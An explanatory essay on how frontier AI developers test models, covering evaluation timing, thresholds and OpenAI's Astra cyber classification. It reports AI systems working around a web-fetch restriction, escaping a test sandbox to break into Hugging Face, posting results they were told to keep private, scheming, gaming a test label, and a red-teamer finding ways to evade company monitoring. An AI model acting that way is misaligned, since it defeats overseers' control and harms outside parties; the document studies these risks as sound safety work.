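# Why safety evaluations and red-teaming are treated as a core part of frontier AI development

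## What is tested in a frontier model, and when

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build such models and sell access to them as chatbots, coding assistants and agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). These companies test their models for both usefulness and safety. Some safety evaluations look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Others look for signs that a model acts against the intentions of the people it works for, or for weaknesses in the safeguards that should stop people from misusing dangerous abilities. Red-teaming is one way to run a safety evaluation, in which people or software act as adversaries and search for ways to make a model or its safeguards fail.

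Developers need these tests because a model's abilities form during training rather than being programmed by hand, and developers often fail to foresee them, as Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. A company that trains a model to write better code may also unintentionally make it better at breaking into other people's systems. Regulators of food, drugs, cars and airliners also rely on tests of new products, but the maker of a frontier model may not know what its product can do.

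### From pretraining to public release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Training is part of the research stage, and developers can test the model at several points during training.

Testing can begin before the model exists. A developer planning a large training run can examine its previous models, or train small experimental ones, to try to forecast how the large one will turn out. Shevlane and colleagues recommend this and say that sufficiently worrying results should delay the run. A developer can also set its own conditions for starting. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to meet higher safety and security standards first. But the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei,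 said that no incident had prompted the delay.

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The developer runs a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, through the model and repeatedly adjusts the model to predict the next word better. At intervals the developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a working model, so testers can examine it while training continues. They can learn only so much at this stage, because a model fresh from pretraining continues a text and does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) that outside experts found it hard to bring out the behaviours they were looking for in the raw version of GPT-4.

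In post-training, the next stage, the developer turns the text predictor into an assistant, mainly through reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer or attempts a task, a scoring system rates the result, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rated behaviour more likely. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the ratings are based on human labellers' preferences. In other versions, a program checks whether the model's code runs or its arithmetic is correct. Developers also use post-training to train the model to refuse some requests, such as those for illicit advice.

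A model's behaviour can change considerably between checkpoints during post-training, so developers repeat their tests. OpenAI built automated evaluations for GPT-4 partly to compare checkpoints quickly. For the later GPT-4o, it gave more than 100 outside red-teamers snapshots from different stages of training and safeguard development over several months, according to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). In November 2026, the company agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carry out two assessments centred on its largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

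Next, the developer usually deploys the model internally, for use by its own staff, which widens the model's access. Staff at OpenAI can give a model access to the wider internet and the company's Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). A model with that much access can do damage before any customer has seen it, which is the main reason for testing before internal deployment as well as before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the review that comes before internal deployment. Internal use is also an informal test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by staff exposed kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had missed, after which the company paused access to the model.

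Developers run another round of tests before public release, because release exposes the model to far more people and uses. Shevlane and colleagues give two reasons to continue testing after release. Users find applications and ways of prompting that nobody at the company thought of. The developer also keeps changing the model, by training it on new data or connecting it to new tools, so earlier test results may no longer hold.

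### What it can do, what it chooses to do, and whether the safeguards hold

A tester can ask three questions at any of these points, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best. Testers use whatever prompting, tools, computing time and further training bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They prefer a version that doesn't refuse requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 by giving expert teams 16 hours to work with it on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model's documentation, quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken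 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons.

An alignment evaluation tests how a model behaves, in particular whether it acts against its developer's or user's intentions. Shevlane and colleagues propose looking for resistance to being shut down, attempts to gain power, and collusion with other AI systems. Real findings are often more mundane. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran into limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages and got around them with URL-shortening services. This is an alignment finding because Claude worked around a restriction.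 A capability evaluation would have missed it, since shortening a link takes no skill. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had identified to be minimal.

The remaining question concerns safeguards, the measures that keep a capability from causing harm, such as a trained refusal, a filter on what goes into or comes out of the model, or a limit on who may use it. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen conversations for help with biological weapons. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, the company ran bug bounties against these classifiers, offering rewards to outsiders who found jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. It then compared the results with those of its own automated attacker. Both methods tested the safeguards rather than how much biology the model knows. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety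 Roadmap Updates* (2026) set the aim that the automated attacker should find at least as much as all the bounty participants together, and the company reports that it met this aim in October.

The difference between a capability and a safeguard is clearest when one model comes in two forms, as with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair explains that Fable is available for general use and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is directly available only to vetted users. The two therefore have the same underlying capabilities but give different results when their safeguards are tested.

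The answers also bear on each other. Shevlane and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Under this rule, the capability result comes first and determines how much proof the developer needs on the other two questions. Unreliable safeguards are a nuisance in a weak model but an emergency in one that could guide someone through making a pathogen.

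### Benchmarks, red-teaming and trials with people

In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. It classifies evaluations by the question they are meant to answer and by the method used, and it distinguishes three methods.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring, and software usually runs it. Benchmarks are especially useful for comparing two models or two checkpoints, since both can be tested on the same set. OpenAI built automated tests of this kind for GPT-4. The company wrote prompts meant to draw out hate speech, advice on self-harm or illicit advice, ran them through each version of the model, and used classifiers and human reviewers to determine how often the unwanted content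 appeared.

Red-teamers don't work from a fixed list of questions. They read the model's answer, form an idea of where the weakness lies, and try again. This helps them find problems that nobody had thought to write a question about, but it is a poor way to measure how common those problems are. The results also depend heavily on who does the testing. OpenAI conceded that the experts it chose to test GPT-4 typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that this probably influenced what they tested.

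In practice, red teams find new kinds of failure, and developers then build benchmarks to measure how often those failures occur and whether a fix has worked. When Microsoft was building Bing Chat on GPT-4, more than 50 of its specialists attacked the product in weekly rounds, and the company used the failures they found as starting points for larger sets of test questions, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?* (2023).

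The third method is a controlled trial with human participants. One group attempts a task with the model's help and another with web search alone, and the difference in their results is the model's "uplift". Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that developers rely too much on static benchmarks and red-teaming, and should treat uplift as a core measure because the danger lies in what a person can do with a model beyond what existing tools already allow.

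The Forum also sorts evaluations by objective, which affects their timing. Tests of maximal capability should come after the model has learned to follow instructions and before the developer adds safeguards. Tests of safeguards follow once those are in place, and are repeated whenever the developer retrains the model, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system. The list of objectives has no separate entry for alignment evaluations, which by late 2026 made up a large part of what developers published.

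None of these terms has a settled meaning. *How to improve AI red teaming* (2025), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that people often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the practice has narrowed from a broad exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in single models. A company that says it has red-teamed a model may therefore have tested the model's abilities, its safeguards or both, and readers have to check the details to find out which.

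### From a result to a decision

A test score decides nothing until someone has said what follows from it. Several kinds of document do this work.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a developer says it will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has a cybersecurity threshold called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company places its model Astra at this level because, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to break in through them without human direction, even where the defences are good.

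Developers set out such thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that links test results to decisions on training, security and release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a safety framework, nine of which used capability thresholds.

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a specific activity, such as a training run or a release, is acceptably safe. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains an argument of this kind. Its assessment of misalignment rests on eight numbered claims that critics can challenge separately, including the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

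A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers topics including biological and chemical risk, automated AI research, cybersecurity and alignment. Some of the results are unflattering. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared.

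### Early history, to 2023

Red-teaming began in war games, where American "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". According to CSET, computer security specialists adopted the term for staged break-ins, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large study at Anthropic in which 324 crowdworkers tried to make an AI assistant behave badly. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types of model showed no such trend. The researchers used attack data to train safer versions.

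In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, and engaged more than 50 before the release in March 2023. The Financial Times (2023) reported that each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and that OpenAI used their findings to retrain it. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI reported that the answer was "probably not yet".

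That May, Shevlane and colleagues, including staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed making such tests routine. Developers would evaluate models for extreme risks before and during training, and before and after release, and would use the results to decide what to do next. METR introduced the idea of a company safety framework the same year, and a developer first piloted one in September.

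## Why a test just before release is not enough

Shevlane and colleagues had proposed tests throughout a model's life, but most of the testing that followed came shortly before release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised this pattern in the safety policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in the past work of outside evaluators, including METR. METR still wanted companies to test before release, but it objected that they treated a model as completely safe until then.

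The full case for earlier testing has five premises. Developers discover a model's abilities only after training it. A model can do harm before release. Faults take more work to fix late, when the pressure to release is greatest. Safeguards take time to build. The risk depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Some of these premises have much better evidence than others.

### Abilities that nobody designed

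Developers can't tell what a model can do from its design, so they test it. Forecasting is a partial alternative. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told a US House subcommittee that the latest models' gains were in line with long-term trends, not a sudden jump (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). In early 2025, he said, researchers extended the trend line on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software engineering problems, and predicted that scores would rise from roughly 60% to 87% in a year. He called the forecast largely accurate.

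One of those forecasters was Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers. Yet Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says of evaluations that "they cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". The two positions are compatible because the forecast was about an average score on a fixed set of tasks, while Apollo was writing about whether future models will have goals that conflict with their developers'. Even a good forecast of coding skill doesn't show which security holes a model will learn to exploit. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) adds that both evaluations and forecasts rest on assumptions, such as that the forecaster has thought of all the important threats, and that many of these can't currently be well justified.

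So developers can predict roughly how skilled a model will be, but not exactly what it will do with that skill. This is a good reason to test, but it doesn't by itself justify testing early, since a single thorough examination after training would also reveal the model's abilities. The case for testing early has to come from the other premises.

### Harm before release

METR describes three ways an unreleased model could harm the public. A thief could steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it without the developer's safeguards. An employee could misuse it. Or the model could act on goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company. If staff have already been using the model for months, a test just before release comes too late to prevent the last two. It also does little about theft, which METR says is especially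 hard to guard against after the fact. A company can withdraw a model from customers or its own staff, but somebody can still steal the weights as long as the company holds them.

There is now good evidence that unreleased models can misbehave in ways that affect outsiders. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI reported within days of each other in July 2026. In one, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. In the other, an unreleased model was told to keep its benchmark results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI never intended to release the models behind the break-in. A rule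 requiring a test before release would therefore not have applied to them.

There is less evidence on theft and insider misuse. David Janků's article for the Centre for Future Generations, *Why we should regulate AI before development*, cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model. That case shows that a company can lose control of a model, but not that anyone did serious damage with it. METR and Transformer describe the danger of insider misuse but give no case of it. Their concern is reasonable because staff often work with model versions without safeguards, but it rests on how bad the harm could be rather than on how often it has happened.

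The incidents of 2026 show that release is no longer the only important barrier to harm. Hobbhahn went further and told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that external deployment is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". This seems too strong, because release still gives a model to far more people, some of them malicious. METR itself says that testing before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons.

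### Late repairs and early warnings

Suppose testers discover, a week before launch, that a model cheats on hard tasks. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes two ways a developer can respond. It can fix the faulty scoring that encouraged the cheating and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the problem began, or it can patch the model with training data meant to overwrite the bad behaviour. The later the fault is discovered, the more work the developer loses by going back, and the more attractive the patch becomes. A patch may be adequate if the fault came from one bad dataset, but it is less reassuring if hundreds of training tasks each pushed the model slightly towards cheating.

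An evaluation that needs the final or near-final checkpoint also delays the release for as long as it lasts, whereas evaluators can examine earlier checkpoints while training continues. A company in a hurry therefore has more reason to shorten the final evaluation than any earlier one.

It is hard to establish from outside how strong that pressure is in practice. To Apollo, companies' alignment work during development already seems very rushed. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, as ITPro reported in November 2026, alleges a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, but this is only one side's claim. The Centre for Future Generations gives the example of Uber, whose engineers disabled a self-driving car's emergency brake before a fatal crash in 2018 because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious beside its competitors. None of these sources quantifies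 the cost of a late repair. Companies do sometimes stop, as Anthropic did when it postponed pretraining its next model. This premise is plausible, but it is the least well documented of the five.

Companies need time to act on what an evaluation finds. A company that finds its model can help someone make a pathogen may have to build new classifiers, vet its users and tighten its security, and it can't do all of that in the week before release. METR recommends that companies secure their weights before they develop more powerful models, and avoid developing models that their safeguards can't handle. Both recommendations require a company to know roughly what its next models will be able to do. OpenAI did this work late, rebuilding its safety system only after it had paused its staff's access to an unreleased model.

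UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has suggested tying tests to events that are likely to raise the risk. One such event is a model exceeding the previous best scores on general benchmarks, during or after training. Another is an advance elsewhere that lets users get more out of a model they already have. If general skill follows a trend, a developer can use the forecasting that Meserole described to estimate when a model will come near a capability threshold, and start work on safeguards in advance. Such forecasts can also help developers schedule tests, even when they are too vague to replace them.

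An early warning also has to reach someone who understands it. OpenAI admitted that early signs of trouble before the Hugging Face break-in "could have triggered an earlier response". Its agents had used one piece of internal software so heavily that it stopped working. The company investigated and locked the software down, but did not yet understand the scale of what was happening.

### The company as well as the model

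In May 2026 METR published a study of what AI models could get away with inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rob Wiblin explains the study by asking, as a detective would about a suspect, whether the model had the means, the motive and the opportunity. Tests of a model's capabilities and behaviour deal with means and motive. Opportunity depends on what the company lets its agents access, which of their actions it monitors, and how well it protects its systems.

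David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a hostile Claude. He found that changing a single setting could disguise where a model's activity came from and make the company much less likely to monitor that activity. Anthropic fixed the problem within a day, which reduced the risk of using the model without retraining it.

The risk of theft also depends on how a company guards its model. As of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to a model's weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, while Meta and xAI, as far as Wiblin knew, had none. If all five companies held identical copies of one model, some would be easier to steal than others, and testing the model would not show which.

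Rein also expected a misbehaving Claude to be caught within days, or at most weeks. When he gave Anthropic's best internal models 32 strategies for evading the company's monitoring, they did little better than chance at telling the good ones from the bad. The gaps in Anthropic's procedures therefore mattered less than they would have with a model that was better at evasion. This premise is one of the best supported, because looking at either the model or the company alone would have given the wrong answer.

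Testing a whole system is also harder than testing a model alone. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluations, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds more and more sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A company can also change the permissions or monitoring at any time, so an assessment of them may quickly go out of date.

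### Apollo Research and the final checkpoint

In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because these arose much earlier in development. Apollo is right about the timing, but an earlier test would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. The models escaped during a test, when the environment that should have contained them failed. The case is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a final test than for any particular replacement. Apollo proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees.

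Apollo Research had made a more general argument in July about a danger it calls scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while hiding its intentions or abilities from its developers. It argued that a scheming model can escape detection only if it is good enough at choosing its moment that it never does anything blatant while its developers have effective oversight, and its reasoning is so obscure that they can't work out what it would have done in other circumstances.

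A model might not meet both conditions from the start. Partway through training, it could be clumsy or reason openly about deceiving the people training it. Further training might then remove these visible signs but leave the goal in place. An evaluator who saw only the final checkpoint would find a well-behaved model and miss the warning signs in earlier checkpoints.

For this reason Apollo wants outsiders to assess the training run as well as the finished model. They would start by testing intermediate checkpoints. They would also inspect the training data, because a model that schemed during its actual training tasks and scored well on them would have been learning to scheme. Finally, they would review the developer's record of what it changed during training and why. Each change may be sensible on its own, but a developer that repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training the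 model on more pleasant examples may teach it only to sound safe.

Apollo thinks scheming is probably much easier to detect during training, but says it is "very uncertain" about this. It also concedes that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside an experiment, so nobody knows how to test for one correctly. Apollo hopes to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. OpenAI has since accepted part of the proposal. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company as saying that its first embedded assessments focus on models "during training and internal use".

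### Drug trials and test flights

According to material on the summer's incidents from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), effective oversight of AI has to cover models that a company uses internally or hasn't disclosed, whereas a test before public release is enough for most products. Crash tests and clinical trials, for example, mainly protect the customer, who is safe until the car or drug reaches the market.

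Testing an AI model differs from testing an ordinary product in who can get hurt. Transformer imagines General Motors letting its staff drive souped-up trucks around a sealed arena, where they can injure only themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told the publication that an AI model is more like a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and kills people on the ground. Ordinary products can also endanger bystanders before they go on sale, however. Uber was still testing its self-driving car when the car killed a pedestrian.

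Drug and aircraft makers also test during development. A new drug goes through laboratory and animal studies and then small trials before large ones, and engineers test an aircraft's parts long before its first flight. This is a reason to test AI models during development too, but models are harder to contain. Unlike an unapproved drug in a locked cabinet, a model connected to a company's network can act on its own, and a thief can copy it without taking the original.

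METR prefers to compare AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society demands strict security long before anyone uses the research. This comparison fits the problem of theft much better. But an AI developer may not know what its newest checkpoint can do until someone has tested it, whereas a laboratory usually knows which pathogens it has.

### Whether an early result means anything

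An early checkpoint is not the model that customers will use, and its faults may disappear by the end of training, whereas a large clinical trial tests essentially the drug that patients will take. Apollo Research has some evidence on this from testing both an early version of Claude Opus 4 and the version that Anthropic released. The released version schemed half as often as the early one when the instructions gave the model no goal and no encouragement to pursue one, but there was no significant change when the instructions pushed it strongly towards a goal. Apollo had recommended against deploying the early version, and said afterwards that it was still unsure whether this advice had been adequate or too cautious.

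An early test can mislead, and a company that cancels a model because of one bad checkpoint might throw away something it could have fixed. This is a good reason not to judge the finished product by early results, but a much weaker reason not to use them when deciding what to do now. If a checkpoint will have access to a company's code next week, the company needs to know how that checkpoint behaves, even if a later one will behave better.

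Training may have improved Opus 4's scores by making the model less inclined to scheme, or by making its scheming harder to see. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which, but without the early test nobody would have known to ask. The final test is still necessary because it is the first chance to examine the finished model together with the safeguards that the public will encounter.

### Control before development

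Some critics think even early tests come too late. A model checkpoint with dangerous abilities already exists by the time anyone tests it, and someone may steal it or the company may release it by accident. The Centre for Future Generations therefore wants governments to intervene before development begins. Governments would define which systems are too risky to build, require safety guarantees in advance, and cooperate internationally so that companies and countries have less reason to race.

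The Centre for Future Generations also doubts that any test can establish whether a model is safe. Advanced models may recognise a test and hide what they can do. People can alter a model after its developer has tested it, and the Centre cites research in which removing the safety training cost as little as $200. Future agents may also keep learning while in use, which would leave no final version to test.

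The proposal's first premise makes it hard to carry out. If nobody can tell a model's abilities from its design, a government can't use the design to decide which planned systems to forbid. It could limit size or computing power, but that would block some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones. To do better, it would need evidence from tests of earlier models and smaller experimental ones. The Centre calls testing "necessary but not sufficient", and METR agrees that companies should refrain from developing models they can't handle. The two differ mainly over whether companies or governments should make that decision, and over how much proof of safety a developer should have to give before it starts.

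The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes a harsher criticism. It argues that evaluations make sense only where regulations require companies to act on the results, that no such regulations exist, and that work on evaluations diverts effort from passing them. If this is right, testing earlier would only mean that warnings are ignored sooner. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that companies sometimes act voluntarily, but the companies themselves decided when to stop and when to restart. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have similar doubts but would keep evaluations. They would make developers justify the assumptions behind them, and would require any regulation that relied on evaluations to halt development when the results showed unacceptable danger.

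## Capability evaluations: measuring whether a model could do serious harm

Barnett and Thiergart's demand that developers justify their assumptions applies most strongly to capability evaluations, because nobody can ethically test for serious harm directly. To estimate whether its model would help a terrorist release a pathogen, for example, a developer has to run a safer test and infer the answer from the results.

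A capability evaluation follows a fixed order. The developer first describes how the model could lead to serious harm, then chooses tasks that can stand in for the dangerous ones. It gets the model to perform as well as it can on those tasks, compares the score with a threshold, and decides which safeguards the model needs. The result is of little use if the tasks are unrelated to the danger, however carefully the testers score the model.

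### From a route to harm to a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions that a capability must meet before the company tracks it. The capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must also be able to measure it. The harm must go beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. These are also the most common concerns in the twelve company policies that METR compared. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in 2025 because it didn't meet the conditions.

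Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical when it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. In biology, High means giving meaningful help to a novice with only a basic technical background who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Critical means enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or carrying out the whole process without human help. A model at High needs safeguards before release, while one at Critical also needs them during development. At Critical, the 2025 text commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

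Companies set these thresholds in different ways. According to METR, xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft uses verbal descriptions of four levels of risk. Outsiders can check a score more easily, but a benchmark can go out of date within months. A verbal threshold lasts longer but leaves the developer to decide what counts as "meaningful" help.

A threshold's wording also determines which models it misses. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold for cybersecurity is vague and requires a model to automate attacks, when AI might make human hackers far more effective before it can replace them. This is a good objection, because a criminal gang that works ten times faster with a model's help is dangerous even if it still has to direct every attack.

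### Tasks that stand in for the danger

OpenAI believes that laboratory work is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a biological weapon. A novice lacks the tacit knowledge that people pick up by doing experiments, and doesn't know what to do when an experiment fails. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on four sets of questions about laboratory problems. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results, with thresholds that OpenAI based on the performance of human experts.

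| Subject of the questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Virologists wrote the 322 virology questions, and a model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement from a list and no false ones. The 36 experts who tried them averaged 22.1%. Astra easily beat that average and also passed two of the other thresholds when refusals counted as correct, so OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution. The company suspects that two of the four tests have become too easy to be useful and may retire them.

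The tests for Critical had to measure something closer to original research. OpenAI had Astra predict unpublished experimental results from its scientific collaborators, which the model could not have seen in training. In one test, Astra had to predict how well three newly studied bat coronaviruses would enter cells through a receptor found in 35 mammals. It scored 0.42, below the threshold of 0.75, and also fell short in the other three tests. OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached Critical in biology.

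This conclusion depends on OpenAI's thresholds, which it admits were difficult to set. For three of the four tests, it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The coronavirus task is also only an indirect measure of the danger, because the experiments used viruses that could not reproduce and the model had to predict the behaviour of existing proteins rather than design new ones. OpenAI acknowledges that real design problems would be more directly relevant.

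A test can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to biology. In an older OpenAI test, the model had to pick out which proteins in a group of five would bind to a target. OpenAI hadn't told the model that only one protein in each group would bind, but some checkpoints inferred this from a label in the test software containing "single_true". The company has retired the test.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking stand-in tasks against each other. Before researchers use a task to judge a distant danger, they should show that performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks, for instance by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in new data. This would rule out bad tests, but researchers still couldn't check whether even the most realistic harmless task predicts what would happen in an actual attack, because nobody can run the attack.

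### Why weak elicitation makes a model look safe

A score measures what the testers managed to get out of a model, which may be less than what it can do. Testers can easily miss an ability that a model has, but they can't elicit one that it lacks, so errors in elicitation mostly lower the score. A high score is therefore good evidence of ability if nobody has cheated and the model hasn't seen the answers before, whereas a low score may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough.

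OpenAI aims to draw out as much capability in testing as an attacker could. Its framework requires testers to use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. If the company plans to publish a model's weights, testers should also consider training the model further, since an attacker could do the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Only seven of the twelve policies METR compared include a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities.

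Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how testers count its refusals. Astra scored 63.33% on the tacit knowledge questions, well below the 80% threshold, but it had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. The higher figure is too generous, because Astra may not have known every answer it withheld. A better solution is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not learned to refuse, as OpenAI did for its Critical tests in biology.

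The result of an evaluation also depends on how long the model is given. When OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a web browser, the model first succeeded after 29 hours, so a test that ended after a day would have recorded a failure. Astra could also run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, which few routine tests would allow.

The number of attempts has a similar effect. If a model succeeds one time in five and its attempts are independent, it has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn software flaws into attacks. Because an attacker may need only one success, OpenAI's version gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes complete control. Averaging over single attempts would make the same model look much less dangerous.

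Testers can't be sure they have found the best method, and somebody may find a better one after release. A model might also underperform on purpose, in which case OpenAI's framework calls for either a method that overcomes the problem or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI's cybersecurity scores rose quickly before Astra. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High. By September the capture-the-flag exercise had become so easy that it no longer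 separated new models from one another, so OpenAI retired it.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of evaluations and expert assessments. The finding was weaker than a conclusion that Astra had reached Critical, but it allowed OpenAI to tighten security while it gathered more evidence. The company isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

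A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Hardened systems have extra defences against intruders.

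Part of OpenAI's evidence came from ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running JavaScript. Astra scored 100%, even when OpenAI limited its reasoning as much as the test allowed. But it may have remembered some of the answers. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that to take control. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

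The expert-led tests came closer to a real attack. OpenAI's specialists supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but that browser lacked some of the public version's defences. When asked to adapt its attack to the public version, Astra succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took less than 12 hours to find a way to turn an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

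OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges from Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The challenges involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, and Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and a widely used cloud database. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

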